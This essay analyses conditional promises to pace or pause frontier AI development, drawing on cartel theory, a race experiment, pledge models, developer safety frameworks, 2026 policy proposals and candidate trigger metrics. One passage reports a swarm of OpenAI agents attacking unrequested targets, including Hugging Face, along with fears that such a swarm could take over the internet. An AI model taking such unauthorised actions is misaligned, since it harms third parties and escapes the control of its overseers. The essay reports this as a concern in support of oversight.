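After the lag, each firm in this model sees exactly how far its rival has got. Evidence about real developers would be less clear. For example, a jump in a data centre's power use could come from a forbidden training run or from ordinary customer demand.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel with this problem. Its members agree to limit their output to keep prices high. Each firm knows its own output but not the others', and all of them see the market price. The price falls if somebody secretly overproduces, but it also falls if demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a "trigger price". Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period and then return to the restricted output. (This trigger is evidence about conduct, so it corresponds to a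 compliance check rather than to an alarm about danger.)

In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows this. When the price falls, they can be sure that weak demand is the cause, but they start a price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, every firm could overproduce without risk and would do so. The agreement holds because the extra profit from producing a little more exactly balances the added risk of setting off a price war. The firms also need a public signal, since they can switch together only if they all observe the same thing.

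In an example from Green and Porter, firms check prices weekly, and each week there is a 2.5% chance that weak demand alone sets off a ten-week price war. The cartel averages about one war a year and spends a fifth of its time in price wars, even though no member cheats.

In the hidden-capability model, a firm that detects cheating retaliates by racing forever. Under that rule, a pacing agreement would have only about a 27% chance of lasting a year if innocent events looked like cheating in 2.5% of weeks. Developers with imperfect evidence would do better to make retaliation temporary.

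Even a temporary race could be dangerous, because the capability gained in it remains. A price war, by contrast, benefits customers, and prices recover afterwards. In the illustrative example, ten weeks of racing set off by a false reading would put both firms above the safety threshold, and they would then have to pause for another ten weeks while safety caught up. At a hazard of 0.20, those twenty weeks would carry about a 7% chance of disaster.

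Developers could have fewer false readings if they demanded less restraint of one another. Green and Porter note that such a cartel usually does best by restricting output somewhat less than a monopolist would, which makes price wars rarer or shorter. By analogy, developers might find a moderately slow pace easier to maintain than a very slow one, because they would have less to gain from cheating. They could also improve the evidence they have about one another, as successful cartels have often done by setting up joint sales agencies or reporting regularly to one another or to third parties, so that they did not have to rely on punishment alone.

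The best-known test of the theory uses the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railroads in the 1880s. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether prices reflected switches between cooperation and competition. He rejected the alternative that changes in demand and costs alone explained the movements in prices and quantities. His estimates were close to the example above, in which there is one price war a year and it lasts ten weeks.

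This shows that the railroads switched between two kinds of behaviour, but not necessarily for the reason in the theory. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, re-examined the cartel and found "some support" for Green and Porter's predictions. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity market dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, added data on grain prices in Chicago and New York. An earlier version of that work (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2009) found that unexpected shocks in commodity markets, not cycles in demand, set off the unstable periods. This broadly fits the idea that firms react to surprises they cannot tell apart from cheating.

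*The JEC Revisited* argues instead that indebted firms are less likely to keep a cartel agreement, and the railroads were heavily in debt. A cartel of express companies, which were all creditors, had no breakdowns in the same period. If this is right, a developer's finances could affect whether it keeps to a slower pace, even when everyone can see what it is doing.

### How people behave in a simulated race

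Equilibrium models describe what firms would do if they calculated perfectly, whereas *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested what people do. Of the 471 people the researchers recruited online, 340 finished, and the analysis covered 338. Each participant ran a company in a race against another participant's.

In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Unsafe choices also earned more points in each round, but they raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything. For a player who always chose unsafe development, this chance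 was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After each round, players could see what their rival had chosen.

Participants chose unsafe development 58% of the time. The rate was 64% in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% in the groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60% and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

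Players in the 60% group often chose unsafe play, even though two players who were always unsafe would average only about 27 points each, compared with 59 if both were always safe. Seeing each other's choices without any lag did not prevent this. But they had no way to talk or make an agreement beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show how well visibility works when combined with a promise.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. In more detailed regressions, they were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high for a player who had just chosen safe development.

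The effect in the paper's title is less certain. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step that a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing unsafe development. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the regression left out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). In simpler regressions that did not group players by their previous choices, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to be unsafe. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and they caution that the associations may not be causal.

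A stylised experiment like this can show that a race is enough to produce unsafe choices, even among people with no shareholders and only a few pounds at stake. It can also suggest mechanisms to look for in real companies, such as taking a risk because a rival has taken one. It can't be used to estimate how often a developer would break a pacing agreement, because a company's board has months to decide, lawyers to consult and billions of dollars to lose. The risk in the experiment also fell only on the winner, while the disasters that developers fear would hurt everyone. This difference could make real firms more careful than the participants, or less careful if each thinks its rival will cause the disaster anyway.

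### Pledges with penalties

The participants could not make binding pledges. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues modelled a similar race with binding pledges in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). Before the race, each player may pledge to develop safely. The pledge binds only if both players make it, so it is a simple conditional commitment. If a player pledges and then develops unsafely, an outside institution can slow it down, or its rival can do so at the expense of some of its own speed. A player that refuses to pledge may take risks without punishment.

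The model simulates a population of 100 players who compete in pairs. Strategies that earn more tend to spread because other players copy them, and no player plans ahead. The main results assume that unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and that the prize for winning is very large.

Without pledges or penalties, the outcome depends on the chance that an unsafe winner loses everything. Above about 78%, safe development spreads by itself. Between 33% and 78%, the players would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe development tends to spread. Below 33%, they do better if everyone takes the risk. This last comparison includes only the players' own gains and losses, so it could be badly wrong for a technology that also endangers outsiders.

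When players can pledge, a conditional strategy dominates in the lower part of the middle range of risk. Players using this strategy make the pledge, develop safely if their rival also pledges, and punish a rival that breaks its pledge. If the rival refuses to pledge, they develop unsafely, so the rival can't exploit their restraint. At low risk, most players refuse to pledge and race openly. Punishing every unsafe player, whether or not it had pledged, would suppress this risk-taking too, which Han and colleagues regard as over-regulation.

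The same strategies dominate whether punishing slows the punisher a little or a lot. In the first case, the punisher loses 0.3 units of speed and the cheat loses 1, which leaves the cheat at 0.5, half the speed of a safe player. If the punisher also loses a full unit, unsafe development is more common in the middle range and some players pledge falsely.

When an institution punishes cheats, a penalty of 0.5 units works less well in the middle range than a penalty of 1. The smaller penalty slows a cheat to the speed of a safe player, but the cheat still gains by skipping precautions. A penalty that only cancels the speed advantage of racing may therefore be too small.

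Few developers could slow a rival's research directly, and Han and colleagues suggest damaging the public reputation of any developer that cheats instead. In their model, players discover a breach by the next round, but with a long deployment lag, a developer could break its pledge and win the race before anyone found out.

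## The promises proposed and made so far

Han and colleagues fixed the wording of the pledge before their simulated players could sign it. Real developers would have to write their own. The most detailed draft they could start from is *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It proposes that when one company finds that its model is dangerous enough, every frontier developer should stop some of its work.

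### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett's scheme starts with tests of every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping somebody develop a biological weapon. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work. During the pause, the developer isolates the failed model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. Developers resume only once they reach a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest making more demanding than the threshold that triggered the pause. For example, a model that failed one set of tests might have to pass a harder and more varied set before work resumes.

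Besides pausing work on the failed model, participating developers would stop training and releasing similar models, restrict access to similar ones already on sale, and hold back research papers that could help others build them. Nobody can restrict access to a model whose weights are already public, so they would also have to keep the weights of their frontier models private. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether developers should also stop doing related research.

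The scope of the pause depends heavily on which models count as "similar". Similarity could be judged by design, size, training data or the computation used in training, and Alaga and Schuett leave the choice to later research. Under a narrow definition, a rival with an equally capable model of a different design could argue that the pause did not apply to it. A broad definition would prevent this, but every failed test would then trigger something close to a general halt. Alaga and Schuett also leave the danger threshold open, though they want it to be very high, because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that dangerous models pass the tests.

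Experts seem to support conditional pauses in principle. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts, in which 98% agreed that labs should test for dangerous capabilities and 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous ones. But the statement about pausing did not specify whose model had to be dangerous, so the result is weak evidence of how many experts would want a lab to stop because of a competitor's model.

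### Four versions of the scheme

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority over the tests and the pause.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who tells other developers | Who decides when work resumes | What enforces the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Anyone, since results are public | Each developer for itself | Public pressure and whistleblowers |
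| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The developers together | The other developers, through contractual penalties |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for everybody | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator, through fines |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest to arrange, because nobody has to promise anything. Developers publish their test results before releasing a model, and outsiders can then press them to stop. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions. Companies may not want to publish embarrassing results, and those that pause can resume whenever they like. Developers whose own models passed would probably resume first.

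A pausing agreement is a contract between the developers. Alaga and Schuett doubt that companies would sign one, and a company that did could still break it and pay the penalty. The agreement might also violate competition law. They suggest instead that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could make pausing a condition of membership. Each company would then make its promise to the Forum rather than to its competitors.

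Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor version the most promising for the near term. Every developer signs a contract with the same auditor, which tests all their models, announces any failure and decides when work may resume. This resembles the Testing Board in the invented clause. All the companies face the same tests and thresholds, and an outsider has less reason to go easy on them. But the companies would be giving one organisation the power to cost them billions of dollars. Alaga and Schuett think developers might accept this only if they trusted the auditor, considered the tests objective enough, and saw their main competitors join too. In 2023, the only candidate Alaga and Schuett could name was ARC Evals, which later became METR.

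It could be hard to keep other auditors out of the market, because auditing is profitable and the big accounting firms would have good reason to hire AI experts and compete for the work. Developers could then choose whichever auditor interpreted the thresholds most leniently. Alaga and Schuett allow for several auditors, as long as all developers must stop when any auditor declares a failure. This rule still favours lenient auditors, because a developer with a strict one is more likely to stop the whole industry and to be the company under investigation. Auditors might also hesitate to declare a failure if they expected their clients to sue them for lost profits.

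A legal requirement would not depend on companies being willing to sign. It is also the only version that gives an elected government a part in the decision, which Alaga and Schuett think is necessary if the danger is to public safety. They want the law to eventually require pausing, but they worry that legislation will take too long, that companies will lobby for weak rules, and that regulators will have reasons not to enforce them.

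Nobody had tried any version of the scheme when it was proposed, and the paper acknowledges that its benefits rest on "abstract plausibility considerations". One such benefit is that developers have a reason to share safety research with their rivals if a single failure stops everybody. That seems plausible, but the same rule also gives them all a reason to hope the tests are easy.

### Promises by states and by employees

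In 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty between states, including at least the United States and China. The signatories would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, would decide when that had happened.

Under a treaty like this, a company could not opt out by refusing to sign. The institutes are also independent of the companies whose models they would judge, though not of their own governments. If the American institute declared that a Chinese model had crossed the line and the Chinese institute disagreed, the treaty would need a rule for deciding whose judgment counted. Both governments would also have to agree in advance on what "too close" means.

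A proposal from May 2026 would have individual researchers make the promise instead of their employers. Each would pledge to stop working on more capable models for a set number of months if enough researchers at each frontier lab signed the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or work only on safety. The proposed labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The pledge does not yet specify the number of months or signatures, because researchers would first have to be surveyed about the terms they would accept.

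The commitment here takes effect once enough researchers have signed, whether or not a model has failed a test, so a researcher who signs early gives up nothing until then. Treaties often work the same way. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's estimated consumption of the chemicals in 1986. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, needed 55 states, including enough industrialised ones to account for at least 55% of all industrialised states' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

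A participation threshold can give one reluctant party a veto. The United States had produced about 36% of the emissions that counted towards the Kyoto Protocol's threshold, and Russia about 17%. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the remaining industrialised countries could meet the threshold with Russia (about 64%) but not without it (about 47%), so Russia could decide whether the treaty took effect. Russia eventually ratified the treaty, which came into force in February 2005.

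The researchers' pledge gives the staff of every lab a veto. If each of the seven labs independently had a 70% chance of reaching its quota, all seven would reach it only about 8% of the time. At 90% each, all seven would succeed slightly less than half the time. In reality the chances would not be independent, because researchers would watch the public tally and become more or less willing to sign depending on what others did. A rule more like Montreal's might require two thirds of all the researchers and, say, five of the seven labs. One lab could then no longer block the walkout, but it could keep working during it, and researchers elsewhere might refuse to sign on those terms.

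The Montreal and Kyoto thresholds were based on the substances that caused the harm, so a treaty that met its threshold covered a large part of the problem. A count of researchers may be a worse measure of AI progress each year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. A walkout by researchers would slow development less as those systems do more of the work.

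Researchers would also take personal risks that companies and states don't. Some could lose their jobs, and those on American work visas would then have about 60 days to find another sponsor. To protect them, the organisers would publish each lab's tally under a label such as "Org A". Researchers would then know that one lab was holding up the pledge, but not which one. Even a tally that never reached its threshold would give outsiders better evidence than an open letter of how many researchers would stop if others did.

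### What developers have put in writing

Developers' own conditional promises are mostly shorter and vaguer than these proposals. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition for the promise to apply.

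This would remove a competitor from the race without anybody having to pause. But OpenAI would have to decide whether its rival was close to building AGI and whether it deserved trust, and the charter doesn't assign either judgement to an outsider. Because companies release models some time after building them, OpenAI would not know how capable its rival's best model was. Few companies seem likely to conclude that a competitor is the safety-conscious one.

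More recent promises are in developers' safety frameworks, which follow the if-then format described earlier. Several include a condition that lets a developer do less about safety if its rivals do less, which works in the opposite direction from a joint pause. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and then announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind says in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopts its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Meta's 2025 framework counts only the catastrophes that its model would "uniquely enable", so the model would no longer be over the threshold if a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible.

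Each of these clauses is reasonable for one company, because withholding a dangerous capability that is already on sale elsewhere gives the public little extra protection. Together, however, they could lead other companies to weaken their safeguards after one company is careless. If a developer released a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI could relax its requirements, and Google DeepMind would then have two examples of other companies not following similar protocols.

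Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to make them safe, regardless of what its competitors were doing. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A condition like that makes sense for a company that fears handing the lead to somebody worse, but it could never produce a joint pause, because only one developer can be far ahead of all the others. In a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is probably strongest, no developer would stop even if all of them had adopted the rule.

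The June 2026 statement that Tech Trenches criticizes does cover close races. Anthropic said in it that it expected to slow down or pause if the other developers verifiably did so. This is weaker than a promise, and the requirement for verification means that Anthropic could decline to act until somebody found a way to check on its rivals. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was similarly asked in an interview at Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country paused, and he replied, "I think so." His answer to this hypothetical question did not bind Google. But if both companies mean what they say, they would each prefer a joint pause to a race, and they lack the kind of assurance that a public signal and a compliance check could provide.

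### From the open letter to a draft law

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. Amodei linked to it in September, when he published his own plan with the same goal. He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

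Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators lasting access, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers. In the second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei expected some of this coordination to need government support for legal reasons. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

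Anthropic itself committed only to giving outside evaluators access, and that commitment was unconditional. The limits on progress were a proposal for other companies and governments to agree to, and included no trigger or maximum pace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that he also supported access for evaluators. Agreement on the general aim came within hours, but nobody named an event that would oblige them to act on it.

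At the end of September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei considers the steps it advocates similar to his own first step. Its auditors and board committees, described earlier, could become useful parts of a conditional commitment, but published accounts of the accord describe no event that would make the signatories pause.

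On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

- Developers would assess the risks of each new frontier model, as described earlier, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the models, and the government could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
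- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A waiting period would have to pass before a much more capable model could help to improve later ones.
- The law would moderate how quickly capabilities advance across the industry.

The final principle is the closest to a conditional pause. Under it, the law would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes this as giving the authorities the power to stop such models.

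This would give the promise a certifier and legal force, which the developers' earlier statements all lacked. It is still closer to a common standard than to a common signal, because the authorities would block only the model that reaches the threshold. Drafting the law also poses a practical problem, because nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until it is at least partly trained. The authorities would have to rely on forecasts or test the model repeatedly during training. They would also have the power to block a model without being required to use it. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", but an official under political pressure could presumably follow the process and still let a model through.

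The waiting period depends much less on judgement. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, and Mynavi News adds that the responsible agency could extend it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has begun its own trial with a wait of only 14 days. If training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow up to four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait up to six. This supports the criticism of Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, who calls the waiting periods "too fast" in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The rule would prevent a runaway process lasting days or weeks, but could permit progress much faster than today's.

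OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. Besides the capability thresholds discussed earlier, it wants limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which could rise as safety techniques and people's abilities improve. OpenAI thinks the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Diario TI notes in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, citing Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), that OpenAI does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. In Diario TI's view, the main difference between the two companies is that OpenAI would leave the decision to an agreement between labs, while Anthropic would leave it to the law.

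OpenAI also wrote that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control of it, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment. This is also a conditional promise, and in one sense it is much stronger than any six-month pause. But OpenAI itself would decide whether the condition held, and it could continue for as long as it believed people would stay in control.

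Whether Congress will pass anything like Amodei's five principles is uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but has doubts about Anthropic. Common Dreams reports his complaint that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have restricted the government's ability to block dangerous models. Bullock says Anthropic could prove him wrong by supporting a strong bill, which seems a fair test of how seriously to take Amodei's essay.

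### Is a pause infeasible?

Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason is about feasibility, and it applies mainly to a pause that China does not join. The blogger thezvi makes this point and would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, the disagreement is about how to bring China in, and something like the Conditional AI Safety Treaty is worth trying. If not, assurances about rivals will not change his mind.

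Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that people exaggerated the danger of China catching up. They expected pauses to be too short for it to catch up meaningfully, American export controls to limit its supply of advanced chips, and Chinese companies to have less incentive to build frontier language models because they feared their own government. The last expectation now looks wrong, since Alibaba and DeepSeek are serious competitors in such models. The other two are still somewhat persuasive. Amodei argues that export controls, tighter data-centre access and better security would let democracies slow down without losing their lead, and the same measures would probably also protect that lead during a pause of a few weeks. His objection is much stronger against a pause with no end date.

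In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models and accepted what it called "a real competitive cost", which shows that one company can pause for a short time. There is no precedent for a joint pause that rivals can verify.

Other critics think conditional rules do too little. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models case by case is bound to fail, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. Companies might then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to any promise with a trigger, including the invented clause, because a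 company may continue whenever the trigger misses a danger. It also applies to ending an unconditional pause, because somebody will eventually have to judge whether it is safe to resume. If nobody can tell, though, development continues under a conditional promise but not under a ban.

### Does a pause protect incumbents?

A joint pause keeps the leading company in the lead, and a leader that could trigger one might use it against competitors. Alaga and Schuett worry about this, and also that a company lagging behind might trigger a pause to catch up. They recommend transparent testing and whistleblower protection so that a company could not easily fake a failure.

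The size of this advantage depends on the wording. A pause that stops only models close to the dangerous one leaves smaller companies free to catch up to that point. Amodei's principles would apply only at or near the frontier, so a start-up far behind the leaders would have no new duties until it got close. It would then face all of them at once, probably with fewer lawyers and security staff than the leaders have. OpenAI argues that shared standards can protect competition, because without them a more careful company falls behind.

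The behaviour Bullock describes suggests that big companies may be more interested in weak rules that leave them alone than in strict rules that keep newcomers out, which are the usual concern. A conditional commitment could then end up with a trigger so high that it never fires, or a certifier with no power to refuse permission.

The table compares the main promises and proposals. The developers' statements mostly leave the company to judge whether the condition has been met. The designs that use an independent certifier are all still proposals.

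| Promise or proposal | Condition | Action | Who certifies the condition | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor | Any participant's model fails danger tests | All pause similar models and related publications | The shared auditor | By contract, if signed |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | AI comes too close to escaping control | States halt potentially unsafe training | AI safety institutes | By treaty, if ratified |
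| Researchers' pledge | Enough researchers sign at each lab | They stop capability work for some months | The organisers who count signatures | No |
| OpenAI's charter | A trusted rival nears artificial general intelligence | OpenAI stops competing and helps it | Nobody named | No |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may relax its requirements | OpenAI | A permission, not a duty |
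| Anthropic after February 2026 | Its safeguards fall short and it has a significant lead | It may pause | Anthropic | No |
| Anthropic's June 2026 statement | Other developers verifiably slow or pause | It expects to do the same | Depends on a way to verify rivals | No |
| Hassabis's answer at Davos | Every other company and country pauses | He would advocate a pause | Nobody named | No |
| White House Accord | None described | Signatories hire auditors and aim to set up board committees | Not applicable | No |
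| Amodei's fifth principle | A model reaches a threshold without matching safeguards | Authorities can block training or deployment | The authorities | By law, if enacted |
| OpenAI's November 2026 proposal | A model reaches a capability threshold | Its developer shows sufficient safeguards before going further | Nobody named | No |

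## What could serve as the trigger

Amodei and OpenAI both want thresholds that hold models back until safeguards improve, but neither has said where to set the first one. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi complains that Anthropic prefers capability evaluations to OpenAI's measure but "failed to even name a concrete alternative metric".

A good trigger has to meet four criteria. It should fire when models become dangerous and not otherwise. It should fire early enough for developers to stop before the harm happens. Outsiders should be able to see it, because a company is unlikely to stop on evidence that only its rival holds. And it should be hard to manipulate, both for a leading developer that wants to continue and for a trailing one that wants the leader to stop.

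It is hard for a signal to pass all four tests. Usually only the developer has the best evidence of danger, and public evidence tends to arrive months later.

### Failing a test for dangerous capabilities

The most direct candidate is a test of whether a model can cause the harm, for example by breaking into a computer network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Developers run most of these tests themselves, sometimes with outside testers, and usually publish the results when they release a model.

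In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first Anthropic model to trigger the company's stricter "ASL-3" protections. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, evaluators had found that it might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that the company's modelling suggested "this might be possible". A company can sensibly take its own precautions on that basis, but it would be a weak trigger for a shared pause, because rivals would have to stop over an uncertain finding that they could not examine.

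The same episode shows how easily a developer can move a threshold it wrote itself. In 2023, Anthropic promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define the next level, ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of it. When it released Opus 4, its policy had general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests. Anthropic told Obsolete that an October 2024 revision had replaced the earlier system. A joint commitment would need a text that no single signatory could revise.

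Anyone drafting a commitment in late 2026 would also have to account for risks that current models already pose. In June, Amodei argued that Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models carry real risks for finance, critical infrastructure and national security, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. He called for mandatory outside testing covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. A trigger set at "the first model with serious cyber risks" would therefore be met on the day the developers signed. They would need to agree on a higher threshold and on a test for a capability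 that no model yet has.

### Measures of general capability

A general measure avoids having to guess which danger will come first. The best known is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the length of task that the model completes at a chosen success rate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR built its original scale from three benchmarks. One has 66 small software tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, and another has problems on which most experts can make progress in 8 hours.

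Whether a trigger based on task length has been met can depend on the success rate it requires. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of 4 hours and 49 minutes half the time, but only 27 minutes at an 80% success rate. A promise to stop at one hour would therefore have taken effect at the 50% rate but not at the 80% rate. The upper limit of the 50% estimate was over 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from limited data. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, going from 4 hours 49 minutes to 20 hours would take about eight months.

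In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. The invented clause would be triggered when a model succeeds on half of a set of month-long tasks. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, so these tasks would have to be about ten times as long as those METR could measure reliably. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, models would reach month-long tasks in about 13 months, so somebody would have to start writing the tasks well in advance.

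Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes a broader measure called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Epoch can then compare models that took different tests, and add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. This is useful because a single benchmark can quickly become too easy. Anthropic notes that success on one benchmark, which requires AI systems to reproduce research results, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Epoch's figures from September 2026 put GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, at 167 and the recent trend at about 14 points a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 15.

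METR and Epoch publish their results, and neither is a frontier developer. They update their results after testing a new model, not on a fixed schedule. Their scores are only a loose measure of danger, because a model could get better at programming without becoming more willing to deceive anyone, or the reverse.

### Four months' warning

Suppose the developers agree to stop when any model scores 5 points above today's best on an index where the top score rises by 15 points a year. A model should reach that threshold in 5/15 of a year, which gives them four months' warning.

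If the index rises 15 points a year, an error of 2 points shifts the trigger date by about seven weeks. A trigger due in four months would fire after about two and a half months if the index reads 2 points too high, or after about five and a half if it reads 2 points too low. Scores also move in jumps, so a single new model could take the index from well below the threshold to well above it without warning.

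The lag between training a model and releasing it causes a larger problem. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's 5 November 2026 report on Anthropic's progress described three unreleased models, whose training runs finished in July, August–September and September–October. The oldest had existed for at least three months. An index that rises 15 points a year gains 3.75 points in three months. If the best internal model is that far ahead of the best public one, it is only 1.25 points below the threshold instead of 5, and a developer will cross the threshold in one month instead of four.

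If progress doubles to 30 points a year, the public score reaches the threshold in two months. But at that rate, a three-month lag means the best internal model is 7.5 points ahead of the public score, so it has already crossed the threshold.

The developers can allow for this by setting the threshold below the level they actually fear. The necessary margin is roughly:

margin = growth rate × (deployment lag + time to certify and stop) + measurement error

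With a three-month lag, one month to certify and stop, and a possible error of 2 points, the margin is 7 points at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. If the index covered internal models as soon as they finished training, the margins would fall to 3.25 and 4.5 points. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to give the index earlier access, since it could let them go further before the trigger stopped them.

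According to Parekh, Amodei notes that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A three-month lag in the public index could therefore be as long as the leader's lead, so rivals watching the index might not know who was ahead.

### OpenAI's perplexity measure

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes measuring something closer to the training process. Parekh reports that Amodei, in his November essay, credited OpenAI for this measure.

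Language models process text in pieces called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. To measure how well it has learned, researchers give it text that they kept out of its training data and record the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then:

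log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower score means better predictions. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model gives the correct token a typical probability (the geometric mean) of about 37%. At 0.76 this rises to 47%, and at 0.69 to 50%.

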